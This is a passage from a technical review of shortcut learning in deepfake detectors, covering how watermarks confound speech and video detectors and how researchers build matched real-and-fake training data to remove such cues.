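In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that such units can isolate a shortcut. In their skin-cancer images, half of the benign cases but only 0.5% of the malignant ones contained a coloured bandage. They switched off the 1% of units that most closely followed the presence of a bandage. With 25 labelled images per group, the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 rose from 33.5% to 74.9%. For AlexNet, it rose only from 38.6% to 52.8%, so the units do not always separate the cue as well.

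The researchers already knew about the bandages and had images labelled for them, so they were not searching for an unknown cue. On Waterbirds, they could switch off up to about 70% of the units before accuracy fell. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also suggests that many of the units matter little to the classifier. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut would still have to sort through them. A unit's name is also only a guess at what it responds to. If the images that activate it most all show beaches, it may respond to sand, bright light or the horizon, and the only way to find out which is to change them one at a time.

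### When a search finds nothing

Steinmann and colleagues note that detection methods rest on assumptions that their developers rarely state. Because of such assumptions, these searches could all have missed the JPEG difference in GenImage. The difference covered the whole image, so a heat map would have had no particular place to highlight. It also matched the label, so few items could contradict the shortcut and produce a group of errors, and the link would hardly vary between clusters. Checking the file formats would have exposed the difference in minutes.

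To give a negative result some weight, a tester can measure how often the search finds a planted cue. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the detector uses a shortcut of a certain kind. Let s be the share of detectors with a planted shortcut of that kind in which the search finds it, and f the share of clean detectors in which it raises a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is

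p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose p is 60% and the search raises a false alarm in 4 of 20 clean detectors. If it finds the cue in 18 of 20 detectors that have a planted one, a negative result lowers the probability to about 16%. If it finds the cue in only 10 of 20, the probability after a negative result is still 48%. These figures are probably optimistic, because a planted cue is usually strong and the detector relies on it heavily, as in Adebayo's networks.

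The result also applies only to the kind of cue in the trial. A tester who planted marks in the corners of images can conclude that the detector probably does not rely on corner marks, but learns almost nothing about whether it relies on compression.

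## Watermarks as a cue for "fake"

Companies add watermarks to generated material on purpose, while cameras and microphones normally don't add them. If a developer takes fakes from current generators and real material from ordinary recordings, the watermark is therefore confounded with the "fake" label, however carefully the developer collects and processes the files.

*The Watermark Shortcut* gives the example of Chatterbox, an open-source text-to-speech program from Resemble AI. By default, Chatterbox hides a mark called PerTh in every clip it produces. According to 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*, OpenAI announced at the launch of its video generator Sora 2 that every clip would carry a visible mark. Sora clips also carry a signed record of their origin in their metadata, which most detectors don't take as input.

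Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generators of text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide to compliance. *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), a December note by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, explains that the duty now covers both old and new systems. Article 50(4) separately requires organisations that publish deepfakes to label them. Hamit (2026), in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*, reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. China, South Korea, India and some US states have also begun to develop or enforce rules on generated material, according to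 The Nation's *EU to enforce AI content labelling rules from August 2*.

These rules should raise the share of marked fakes in newly collected training data, but they don't make the mark a reliable sign of a fake. Nobody has to retroactively label material from before 2 August 2026, and people who make fakes to deceive have a reason to remove the mark. The EU duty also covers manipulated material, so a real photograph edited with an AI tool may carry a mark.

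### Decoders and detectors

A decoder is a program that the developers of a watermarking scheme build to detect their particular mark, so it is working as intended when it responds to that mark. If it finds nothing, the item may be real, or it may come from a generator that doesn't use that mark. A deepfake detector that responds to the mark has learned to do so accidentally from its training data, and it may classify unmarked items as real.

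Decoders also make mistakes, but theirs come from chance matches. Suppose a mark carries a 32-bit message and an unmarked recording gives the decoder random bits. The chance that all 32 match is about 1 in 4 billion. But compression and editing damage genuine marks, so the decoder has to tolerate some wrong bits. If it accepts up to 4 wrong bits, the chance of a false match rises to about 1 in 100,000. If it accepts up to 8, the chance is about 1 in 290.

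In October 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact found probable false positives from Google's SynthID Detector, which had just opened to the public. The tool looks for a hidden watermark in material from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao products. It labelled five photographs posted by British politicians as made or edited with Google AI. The politicians all denied, either directly or through their staff, that they had used AI. A more detailed version of the tool for journalists gave a high confidence rating for one photograph and located the watermark in trees in the background. In another, it located the watermark in a patch of grass. Full Fact couldn't rule out that software had made a small AI edit without anyone noticing.

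Google updated the tool on 15 October, and it now returns "Unsure" for all five. After the update, it flagged a photograph from another MP who also denied using AI. Google told Full Fact that its threshold has to balance missed marks against false alarms, and that people who check many images without prior suspicion will see more false alarms.

The reliability of a decoder's positive results depends on how many of the images people check are marked. Suppose a decoder finds 95% of marks and wrongly reports a mark in 1 of every 1,000 unmarked images. If half the images checked are marked, 99.9% of its positive results are right. If only 1 in 1,000 is marked, about half are right. Full Fact did not measure how common such errors are. A stricter threshold or an "unsure" range helps, but balancing the training data between real and fake images would not, because the decoder's task is to detect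 the mark itself.

### Speech detectors trained with and without the mark

To see what a detector learns from marked fakes, Müller and Debus trained two versions of AASIST, a neural network for detecting fake speech, on the logical access data from ASVspoof 2019. They hid the PerTh watermark in every training fake for one version and left the fakes unmarked for the other, the control. They left real speech unmarked in both cases and trimmed the silence that had helped earlier detectors. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which makes PerTh.

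They trained each version three times from different random starting points and tested it on all 71,237 evaluation recordings, varying which classes carried the mark. They also tested on two collections from outside the training data. The table gives average EERs.

| Test recordings | Control | Trained on marked fakes |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, only fakes marked | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| ASVspoof 2019, no marks | 13.8% | 31.2% |
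| ASVspoof 2019, only real speech marked | 16.4% | 74.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019, both classes marked | 12.9% | 17.4% |
| ASVspoof 2021, no marks | 14.3% | 23.0% |
| In-the-Wild, no marks | 18.7% | 27.4% |

A developer who held back part of the marked data for testing would see only the first row and choose the detector with the shortcut. That detector's EER of 74.6% in the third row is worse than chance because it tends to give marked real speech higher fake scores than unmarked fakes.

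When no recording carries the mark, the mark can't affect the order of the scores, so the 31.2% measures how well the detector learned everything else. It learned something, but much less than the control learned from the same speech, as one would expect if the easy cue kept it from learning the harder ones. This also explains why the detector is about 9 points worse than the control on the two outside collections, whose fakes never had the mark, a loss that moving the threshold would not repair.

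With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the detector missed 80% of unmarked fakes, compared with 37% for the control. The control's 37% is high for a detector with an EER of 13.8%, so this threshold suited neither detector. The difference is clearer for real speech. When Müller and Debus marked the real recordings, the detector called 58% of them fake, compared with 0.3% for the control.

The false positive rate was still 58% when both classes carried the mark, although the EER was only 17.4%. The EER is measured at a new, higher threshold, which separates marked fakes from marked real speech fairly well. A user who keeps the old threshold gets the 58% false positive rate.

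The control's EER is about 3 points lower when only the fakes carry the mark and about 3 points higher when only the real speech does, although Müller and Debus write that it barely changes between conditions. Differences between training runs could account for some of this, but both changes are in the direction one would expect if PerTh made speech sound slightly synthetic to a detector not trained on it. The effect is tiny compared with the other detector's range from 0.7% to 74.6%, so nearly all of that range must come from training on marked fakes.

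Two other architectures, Nes2Net and TCM-ADD, behaved the same way. Trained on marked fakes, they had EERs of 0.3% and 0.5% when the test fakes were marked. Without marks, the EERs rose to 20.2% and 21.9%. When the real speech was marked instead, they rose to 80.3% and 67.0%. The EERs of their controls stayed between 5.4% and 10.8%.

### A commercial detector

Every fake in that experiment's training set had the same mark, which is an extreme case. Commercial developers train on speech from many generators, and only some of it is marked. Müller and Debus therefore also tested an unnamed commercial detector, which they could use only by submitting clips.

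For this test they built WASP, a collection of about 7,000 clips in four languages. They generated speech with six text-to-speech systems, after switching off any built-in marking, and added real recordings from two public collections. They then made five copies of each clip, one with each of four marks and one with all four. All copies of a clip have the same voice, words and generator, so a difference in score can come only from the mark or from the program that added it.

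Each row of the table shows the detector's results on 100 clips of real English speech. An average score of 0% means "certainly real", and 100% means "certainly fake".

| Mark on real speech | False positives | Average fake score |
|---|---|---|
| PerTh | 13% | 19.3% |
| SilentCipher | 10% | 13.1% |
| All four | 8% | 15.9% |
| AudioSeal | 7% | 13.0% |
| None | 4% | 7.8% |
| WavMark | 0% | 4.3% |

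PerTh had the largest effect. The vendor confirmed that its training data contained a lot of speech from Chatterbox and two other programs that add PerTh by default, which is a likely cause. If the rows are treated as separate samples, the true increase in false positives could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points because there are so few clips. Comparing copies of the same clips should narrow that range.

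Müller and Debus argue that the other rows also reflect how often the detector met each mark in training. The evidence for this is thin. AudioSeal increased the number of false positives by only three clips, and WavMark, which they describe as having no effect, lowered it by four. This suggests that the marking program can change the score in ways unrelated to a learned link to fakes. The copies with all four marks include PerTh but caused fewer false positives than PerTh alone, so the marks may interfere with each other.

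The commercial detector caught nearly all the fakes with or without a mark, at an average score of about 99%. Müller and Debus explain that a detector trained on so much varied speech has learned real signs of synthesis alongside the mark. A mark then changes the label only of clips near the threshold. Suppose a mark adds 2 to a clip's score and the detector labels clips above 0 as fake. A fake that scores +6 from signs of synthesis alone scores +8 with the mark, so the detector catches it either way. Adding the mark to a real clip at −1 moves it to +1 and makes it a false positive, while a real clip at −5 moves to −3 and still passes as real.

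The AASIST detector had learned so few other traces that, without the watermark, many fakes scored below the threshold. The commercial detector may have the same weakness with generators it wasn't trained on. This test could easily have missed this weakness, because at least three of the six systems in WASP also supplied speech for that detector's training.

### Marking both classes in training

A developer who knows about the mark can remove its link with the label. Müller and Debus retrained AASIST on the original ASVspoof recordings plus a copy of every recording, real or fake, with PerTh added. Half of each class then had the mark, so it no longer helped to predict the label. On unmarked recordings, the new detector had EERs of 14.4% on the 2019 data, 14.6% on the 2021 data and 17.4% on In-the-Wild, all within 1.3 points of the control. Adding the mark to real speech changed the detector's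 false positive rate by less than one percentage point.

The share of marked recordings must be the same in both classes, but it doesn't have to be half. If 40% of the fakes in a collection are already watermarked, the developer can mark 40% of the real recordings and leave the fakes alone. That requires access to the watermarking program, which a company may not release. Müller and Debus used only PerTh, so their result doesn't show whether a detector unaffected by PerTh would also be unaffected by a mark absent from its training data. Someone maintaining a detector would need to repeat the process as new marks appear.

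### Visible marks on video

Visible marks seem to affect video detectors less. In *RobustSora*, Wang, Liu and Sun (2025) started with 3,000 real videos and 3,500 generated by Sora, Sora 2, Pika, Open-Sora 2 and KLing. From these they prepared four categories: real videos, real videos with a Sora 2 mark added, generated videos with their original marks, and generated videos with the marks removed.

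The comparison covered ten models. Nine were trained on real videos without watermarks and generated videos with their original watermarks. The tenth, D3, needs no training. The table shows how many videos each model labelled correctly, averaged over three runs. The last three models in the table are general-purpose models that process both video and text.

| Model | Fake, original mark | Fake, mark removed | Real, no mark | Real, mark added |
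|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeCoF | 73.1% | 66.5% | 78.9% | 71.6% |
| NSG-VD | 71.9% | 66.4% | 77.4% | 71.0% |
| D3 | 69.5% | 63.0% | 74.9% | 67.5% |
| TimeSformer | 72.6% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 69.9% |
| VideoSwin-T | 65.3% | 59.1% | 81.5% | 72.4% |
| MViT V2 | 76.4% | 68.3% | 84.0% | 75.7% |
| DuB3D-FF | 78.4% | 69.3% | 86.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 26.1% | 22.4% | 83.4% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.4% | 51.8% | 76.4% | 73.8% |
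| Video-LLaVA-7B | 71.2% | 61.8% | 60.2% | 53.5% |

Removing the watermarks made all ten models miss more fakes, and adding a Sora 2 mark to real videos caused more false positives in nine. On real videos, the changes for the two Qwen models are small enough to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also tested six detectors with a KLing mark on real videos, and it caused false positives in all six, though somewhat fewer than the Sora 2 mark did.

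As a placebo, Wang and colleagues used the removal software to alter an equally large area elsewhere in the frame and left the mark in place. This lowered detection by no more than 2 points in six detectors, compared with 5.5 to 9.1 points when they removed the mark. A second removal program gave similar results. The placebo may understate the damage from the editing itself, since a detector that can still rely on the mark may be less affected by lost traces. The tests on real videos had no comparable control, such as an unrelated logo of the same size.

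D3 raises a more serious doubt about whether these drops come from a learned shortcut. It measures irregularities in how the picture changes over time and never trains on labelled videos, so it could not have learned that marks go with fakes. Yet it lost 6.6 points when the marks were removed and 7.5 when one was added to real videos, about as much as the trained detectors. A mark can evidently change what a detector measures even if the detector never learned to look for it. D3 was not among the six detectors in the placebo test, so the editing may also explain part of the drop after removal. RobustSora lacks the speech study's control, a copy of each detector trained on unmarked fakes, which would have separated these explanations.

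The best evidence that the trained detectors learned the marks comes from retraining. Wang and colleagues retrained MViT V2 and DuB3D-FF with 30% more fakes, with their marks removed, and 30% more real videos, with a mark added. Detection of unmarked fakes rose from 68.3% to 71.9% for MViT V2 and from 69.3% to 73.1% for DuB3D-FF. The share of marked real videos recognised as real rose by about 3.5 points. Accuracy on fakes with their original marks hardly changed.

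These gains recover only a little over 40% of what the detectors had lost, probably because the marks still predicted the label. If the 30% refers to the size of each class, about 77% of the training fakes and 23% of the real videos carried a mark, whereas the speech study made the two shares equal. The new fakes also introduced another confound. Removal software had processed some of the fakes but none of the real videos, so a detector could have learned to recognise traces of that software. Those traces can't explain all of the gains, because adding only the marked real videos also improved detection of unmarked fakes, by about one point.

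### Why the video effects are smaller

AASIST's miss rate on unmarked fakes was 43 points higher than its control's, while removing the marks lowered the video detectors' scores by only 4 to 9 points. The video detectors probably never learned the marks well. A detector that recognised a mark on every training fake should catch nearly all marked fakes in a same-source test, as AASIST did, but the best video detector caught only 78%.

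The way Wang and colleagues prepared the videos may be one cause. They scaled the shorter side of each video to 256 pixels and kept the central 224 × 224 square. That square is about 43% of a widescreen picture, so the detector never receives a mark near the left or right edge. PerTh, by contrast, is a hidden signal in the sound, and Müller and Debus put it in every training fake.

The visible marks also varied between generators and were weak or missing on some of the Pika and Open-Sora 2 videos. When Wang and colleagues split the results of four detectors by generator, removing the mark lowered scores by 9.7 to 13.8 points on Sora 2 videos and by 2.6 to 6.2 on Pika and Open-Sora 2. They conclude that the prominence of the mark matters more than the detector's architecture. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference somewhat, because removing a more prominent mark also alters more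 of the picture, and the placebo results aren't split by generator.

### Chatbots and the Sora logo

Many people check a suspicious video by asking a chatbot. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes how NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, tested this. NewsGuard made 20 Sora videos about false claims and submitted each one with and without its visible logo. It asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each version, so each chatbot gave 40 answers per version. NewsGuard counted an answer as a failure if the chatbot called the video real or declined to judge.

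| Chatbot | Failures without the logo | Failures with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 38 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Gemini | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

When the logo was present, the chatbots usually cited it as evidence, and it also seemed to prompt them to check the video's claim more thoroughly. This differs from what happened to AASIST, because it is sensible to infer from the word "Sora" on the screen that the video came from Sora, and a person who knew the name would do the same. But the chatbots had very little else to go on. OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, though ChatGPT disclosed this in only 2.5% of the tests. The logo also helps only if the chatbot knows what it means. Grok described one marked video as a report from "Sora News", which does not exist.

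The test included no real videos, so a program that always answered "AI-generated" would have had a perfect score. The test didn't measure how often the chatbots would reject real footage, or whether a Sora logo on real footage would mislead them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* presumes that the versions were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, so the figures describe products from the start of 2026.

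Gemini did much better on five pictures from Google's own image generator, identifying all of them as AI-generated after Chomnalez and Marchl had removed the visible marks. Google says its Gemini app can check images for SynthID, so a decoder probably found the hidden mark in those pictures. Gemini had no decoder to use on a Sora video that had lost its logo.

### Whether a detector should use the mark

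A detector arguably should use the mark. Many people who share generated videos aren't trying to deceive anyone and leave the mark in place, and in those videos it is far better evidence than any faint trace. A detector that ignored it would miss fakes that are easy to catch. Some researchers design marks to help detectors. *The Watermark Shortcut* cites two schemes, AudioMarkNet and FakeMark, that deliberately link a mark to fakes.

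The objection is that anyone can remove or forge a mark. Müller and Debus cite a comparison in which none of 22 audio schemes survived every distortion, and a study in which attackers replaced genuine marks with forged ones almost every time. Wang and colleagues cite similar failures for video. The EU's code calls for companies to use marks that withstand deliberate removal, but Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* notes that liability could be hard to assign if someone removes one. Forgery may be the worse problem for a detector that relies on the mark. A politician who wants to discredit a genuine recording could add a mark to it so that the detector labels it fake.

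Both sides are right about different material. A mark is strong evidence in a random sample of uploads and weak evidence in a recording that somebody had a reason to tamper with. A detector that mixes the mark into a single score can't take account of this, because a score of 90% might come from traces in the sound or from the mark alone, and the user can't tell which. Müller and Debus therefore want the detector to ignore the mark and a separate decoder to check for it. The user then has two results to weigh:

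| | Detector's answer: fake | Detector's answer: real |
|---|---|---|
| **Mark found** | Probably generated, because two kinds of evidence agree | A small AI edit, a forged mark, a decoder error, or a fake that the detector missed |
| **No mark found** | An unmarked generator, a removed mark, or a false positive | No sign of generation, but no proof that the item is real |

The bottom right cell is easy to misread as proof that a recording is genuine. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, warns of a similar false confidence in content marked as genuine. The strength of the evidence in the top left cell depends on how independent the two results are. If the detector has learned to recognize the watermark without anyone noticing, a single forged watermark on a real recording can produce both results, and the user will mistake one piece of false evidence for two that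 agree.

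## Building training data in which the cue says nothing

Adding PerTh to equal shares of the real and fake recordings stopped AASIST from relying on the mark. The same condition applies to any spurious cue c. It must be equally common in both classes:

P(c | real) = P(c | fake).

Even the best possible classifier then gains nothing from the cue alone. But two cues can each meet the condition and still predict the label together. Suppose half the images in each class are large, and half are JPEGs. If all the large real images are JPEGs and all the large fakes are in other formats, neither size nor format alone predicts the label, but a large JPEG must be real. The condition must therefore also hold for combinations of cues.

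### Discarding images and re-encoding files

The simplest method is to discard examples until the cue is equally common in both classes. The invented watermark collection in the first section had 900 marked and 100 unmarked fakes, and 50 marked and 950 unmarked real images. The largest matched set with equal classes has 50 marked and 100 unmarked images per class, which leaves 1,700 of the 2,000 images unused. Repeating the rare images or giving them more weight keeps all the data, but a large network can memorise those images. Neither method works if every real image is a JPEG and every fake is a PNG, because there are no exceptions to keep or repeat.

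Re-encoding works even then, but matching the final format isn't enough. A photograph saved at quality 80 and again at 95 carries traces of both compressions in its pixels, which can distinguish it from a fake saved only at 95. It is therefore better to compress the fakes to the photographs' original quality, as Grommelt and colleagues did, than to save everything again. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, cite a 2013 warning about a similar problem in a collection whose tampered and untouched photographs had different JPEG quality factors.

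Resizing every image to one size has a similar flaw, because shrinking and enlarging leave different traces. Cropping avoids those traces but changes how much of the scene the image shows.

### Random changes to both classes

Developers often apply the same random transformation to both classes, hoping to hide any difference between them. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (Rajan, Ojha et al., 2024) describes a case where this failed. A well-known detector was trained on fakes of 256 × 256 pixels and photographs that were often much larger. The training program cropped a random 8% to 100% of each image and resized the crop to 256 × 256.

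When crops are resized to 256 × 256 pixels, a crop from a 256 × 256 fake is either enlarged or left the same size. A crop from a 640 × 480 photograph has to be shrunk if it covers more than about 21% of the area, which happens in roughly 86% of cases. Traces of shrinking therefore indicated a real image, although both classes had gone through the same program. Rajan and colleagues found that the detector's classification changed when they saved the same image at a different resolution.

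Random JPEG compression has the same weakness. It worked for the unbiased detector that Ricker and colleagues trained, but all their images were originally uncompressed. If the photographs had been JPEGs, they would have been compressed twice and the fakes once. A random transformation makes a cue uninformative only if the result no longer depends on how the image started out. Random JPEG compression also doesn't remove differences in subject between the photographs and the fakes.

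### Blending a face into itself

Making each fake from a real example removes many differences at once, including ones that nobody has listed. For faces, the standard method comes from Shiohara and Yamasaki (2022), in *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images*. Earlier methods had pasted one person's face onto another's. Shiohara and Yamasaki paste a face onto the photograph it came from:

1. Copy the photograph twice. The "source" copy will supply the face and the "target" copy everything else.
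2. Pick one copy at random and change its colours, brightness or sharpness.
3. Resize and shift the source slightly.
4. Outline the face, distort and soften the outline, and turn it into a mask M with values between 0 and 1. In half the cases, weaken the mask by multiplying it by 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.
5. Blend the copies, multiplying pixel by pixel: fake = source × M + target × (1 − M).

The result imitates four common faults of face swaps: a visible seam, mismatched colours, mismatched sharpness, and facial features in slightly the wrong place.

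The real example in each pair is the target copy rather than the untouched photograph, which keeps the changes in step 2 from becoming a shortcut. A recoloured face appears in half the real examples and half the fakes, and so does a recoloured background. Only a mismatch between face and background indicates a fake. The resizing in step 3 affects only fakes, but actual face swaps also involve resizing the face.

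Shiohara and Yamasaki trained a standard network, EfficientNet-b4, on real videos from FaceForensics++ and self-blended versions of them. They used no actual deepfakes, not even to decide which version of the network to keep. The table compares the network's AUCs on other datasets with the best earlier results they list.

| Test collection | Self-blended images | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
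| Celeb-DF | 93.18% | 90.03% |
| DeepFakeDetection | 97.56% | 99.07% |
| DFDC | 72.42% | 71.00% |
| DFDC preview | 86.15% | 80.92% |
| FFIW | 84.83% | 74.47% |

The earlier detectors used different networks, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. The method also can't teach a detector much about fully generated images, which have no pasted face or seam.

### Regenerating whole photographs

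For wholly generated images, developers can use part of the generator itself. A latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion removes noise in steps from a small grid of numbers. The decoder, one half of its autoencoder, then turns the grid into a picture, and the other half, the encoder, does the reverse. Rajan and colleagues skip the noise and pass each photograph x through the autoencoder:

fake = decoder(encoder(x)).

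The reconstruction looks almost identical to the photograph and has the same size and subject. It should also contain the decoder's traces, which every picture from that generator shares. In one version of the training, each photograph appears in the same batch as its reconstruction, and both are cropped the same way. Rajan and colleagues also trained a detector on abstract computer-drawn images and their reconstructions, and report that it worked on natural-looking pictures too. They conclude that how the two classes differ may matter more than what the real images show.

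B-Free, the method of Guillaro and colleagues, also includes the noise-removal steps. It uses a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 built for inpainting, which means regenerating a chosen area of a picture. If no area is chosen, the model regenerates the whole photograph with the same content, and Guillaro and colleagues call the result self-conditioned. They also make fakes in which the model replaces one object, and they either keep the regenerated background or restore the original background. They made six fakes from each of 51,517 photographs, for a total of 309,102.

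They trained the same network on several kinds of fakes and compared the results. The table averages results over seven recent generators and pictures from three social networks. Accuracy is balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on real and fake images, at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

| Training fakes | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from descriptions of the photographs | 93.5% | 61.9% |
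| Reconstructed by autoencoder | 94.6% | 80.7% |
| Reconstructed, with replaced objects | 95.5% | 83.9% |
| Self-conditioned | 94.7% | 81.4% |
| Self-conditioned, with objects replaced by similar ones | 98.0% | 92.2% |
| The same, also with objects of other kinds | 99.0% | 95.2% |
| The same, also with scaling, noise and other changes | 99.3% | 96.4% |

Switching from descriptions to reconstructions raised accuracy by almost 19 points but AUC by only about one. The first detector already ranked most fakes above most real images, but many of its scores fell on the wrong side of the threshold. Better pairing mainly corrected this, which matters because someone checking a new picture has no labelled examples for choosing another threshold. The noise-removal steps alone added less than a point of accuracy. Replacing objects helped far more, perhaps because it taught the detector to look for traces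 in part of a picture.

The tests covered 27 generators. On the material in the table, B-Free averaged 96.3%, while the best of 15 published detectors averaged 75.6%. On three further collections it averaged 90.4% against 83.9%, although on one of them, FakeInversion, an older detector beat it by 96.1% to 86.2%. Guillaro and colleagues also gathered 1,400 copies of viral images, and B-Free was still about 92% accurate on copies posted many days after the original.

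The published detectors differ from B-Free in both network and training data. To separate the two effects, Guillaro and colleagues retrained RINE, one of the six detectors in BIAS-ID, on different sets of fakes. Its accuracy was 65.0% when trained on fakes from ProGAN, an older generator; 75.7% when trained on ordinary latent diffusion fakes; and 83.2% when trained on their own fakes. Much of B-Free's advantage therefore comes from its data, but its network adds at least another 12 points.

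### Dual Data Alignment

An autoencoder's reconstruction of a photograph can look the same as the original but differ in fine detail, because the autoencoder restores some of what JPEG compression removed. In *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) found that SAFE, a published detector, flagged 93% of such reconstructions. The rate dropped sharply when they removed a little of the finest detail. These results are consistent with SAFE treating rich detail as a sign of a fake, but they would also occur if SAFE were detecting genuine traces of the decoder in that detail.

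Dual Data Alignment, or DDA, removes the difference in three steps:

1. Reconstruct the photograph with the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform to both pictures. This describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, each with a coefficient for its strength. Wherever the horizontal or vertical frequency exceeds a threshold, replace the reconstruction's coefficient with the photograph's.
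3. Convert the result, x<sub>syn</sub>, back to pixels and mix it with the photograph: x<sub>mix</sub> = r·x<sub>real</sub> + (1 − r)·x<sub>syn</sub>, with r drawn at random between 0 and a set maximum.

The mixed image is used as the fake example in training. A threshold of 0.5 worked best. If that means half of the range in each direction, only a quarter of the coefficients still come from the reconstruction.

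Chen and colleagues trained the same network on plain reconstructions and on DDA fakes. The table shows balanced accuracy, except for EvalGEN, which contains only fakes. The averages are calculated from the scores for each generator or website, because some averages printed in the paper don't match those scores.

| Test collection | Reconstruction only | With DDA |
|---|---|---|
| DRCT-2M | 95.8% | 97.4% |
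| GenImage, fakes also compressed | 86.2% | 95.5% |
| Synthbuster | 85.2% | 94.7% |
| EvalGEN | 84.0% | 97.1% |
| SynthWildx | 81.8% | 87.3% |
| WildRF | 91.6% | 95.2% |
| Chameleon | 62.8% | 74.3% |

DDA helps on every collection, but the ablation doesn't show why. Steps 2 and 3 remove a spurious cue, but they also make the fakes harder to tell from photographs, which by itself could improve a detector. Chen and colleagues give both explanations.

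DDA's training set took about 0.6 hours to build, compared with an estimated 259 for B-Free, and DDA scored slightly higher on the two collections where Chen and colleagues compared them. DDA did worst on Chameleon, whose real images show widespread editing. Chen and colleagues also noticed that some smartphone photographs contain traces like those of synthetic images, probably because the phone's software enhances pictures with AI. No pairing method can fix that, because the "real" images may already contain generation traces.

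### Learning the reconstructing model's trace

A detector trained on reconstructed pictures rather than generated ones may learn only the marks of the autoencoder that reconstructed them. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the detector of Rajan and colleagues scored between 97% and 100% on the Stable Diffusion, Wukong and Midjourney parts of GenImage, but 50.6% on BigGAN, which is about chance. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of generator that doesn't use Stable Diffusion's decoder. Guillaro and colleagues expect B-Free to fail too on a future generator that works completely differently.

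Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this problem artifact bias in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*. They made a second kind of matched fake by shrinking each photograph to a quarter of its width and height and enlarging it again with SRGAN, a GAN that fills in missing detail. Detectors trained on autoencoder fakes did better on images from diffusion models, and those trained on SRGAN fakes did better on images from GANs.

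Simply mixing the two kinds of fakes gave a disappointing compromise. Li and colleagues attribute this to conflicting gradients, where a training step that improves detection of one kind of fake worsens detection of the other. Their measurements support this only weakly, since the gradients were nearly unrelated on average (cosine 0.015, where −1 means opposite) and pointed against each other in 14 of 50 batches.

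Their remedy is to train a separate expert on each kind of fake, freeze both experts, and train a small network to combine information from six layers of each. The table compares this method with DDA on nine GANs and nine diffusion models, using three sizes and generations of DINO, a family of networks pretrained on unlabelled images.

| Pretrained network | Method | GANs | Diffusion models | Gap, in points |
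|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | DDA | 72.5% | 90.0% | 17.5 |
| DINOv2-L | Two experts | 89.8% | 92.2% | 2.4 |
| DINOv3-L | DDA | 89.2% | 92.5% | 3.3 |
| DINOv3-L | Two experts | 94.1% | 95.1% | 1.0 |
| DINOv3-H+ | DDA | 91.6% | 91.7% | 0.1 |
| DINOv3-H+ | Two experts | 95.1% | 95.8% | 0.7 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the gap falls from 17.5 to 2.4 points. Replacing DINOv2-L with DINOv3-L also closes most of the gap, without any second kind of fake, and the largest network closes it completely. Artifact bias therefore depends on the network as well as the data. The second expert still raises accuracy by about 4 points with the newer networks, but averaging the two experts does not achieve this gain. With DINOv3-L, the autoencoder expert alone scored 91.0% across all 18 generators, the average of both experts 91.3%, and the full method 94.6%.

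The full method also does worse in some cases. With DINOv2-L, it detected 72.1% of EvalGEN's pictures from FLUX, a recent diffusion model, while DDA detected 89.9%. Across 11 collections, it gained an average of 2.6 points. Small differences like this need caution, because Li and colleagues' scores for DDA differ from Chen and colleagues' by 4 points on GenImage and 8 on Chameleon.

Adding more autoencoders doesn't seem to help. When Chen and colleagues combined fakes from three of them, average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.6% for the best one alone. A second source is probably useful only if it produces pictures in a different way. SRGAN does, but its pictures match the photographs less closely in sharpness.

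### When matching erases the evidence

Compressing every image heavily is the easiest way to hide differences in processing, but it also hides the traces left by generation, as it probably did at quality 60 in the tests by Grommelt and colleagues. A detector trained only on such images would have little to learn from. Mildly compressing the generated images to match the photographs, then randomly compressing both classes during training, leaves the traces intact in some examples.

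DDA involves the same compromise. If r were 1, the fake would be an exact copy of the photograph with the wrong label. Accuracy fell when Chen and colleagues raised the maximum for r to 1, and also when they didn't mix the pictures at all. A closer match also requires a more capable network to find the remaining differences. Chen and colleagues had to leave ResNet out of their comparison of networks because its training failed to converge on DDA fakes, whereas Rajan and colleagues had trained a ResNet-50 on plain reconstructions.

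### From JPEG photographs and PNG fakes to a matched set

Suppose a developer has 10,000 JPEG photographs of many sizes and 10,000 PNG fakes of 512 × 512 pixels, all from one latent diffusion model. The developer could match them as follows:

1. **Set test images aside.** Hold back 2,000 photographs and 2,000 fakes before making anything new, so that a photograph and a fake made from it can't end up on opposite sides of the split. *Check:* search for near-duplicates across the two parts.
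2. **Drop unsuitable photographs.** Read the JPEG quality from each file, and keep photographs with a quality of at least 90 and a shorter side of at least 512 pixels. Suppose 5,000 of the remaining 8,000 pass. *Check:* compare the subjects and sources of the photographs kept and dropped, since a strict limit may leave only those from one website.
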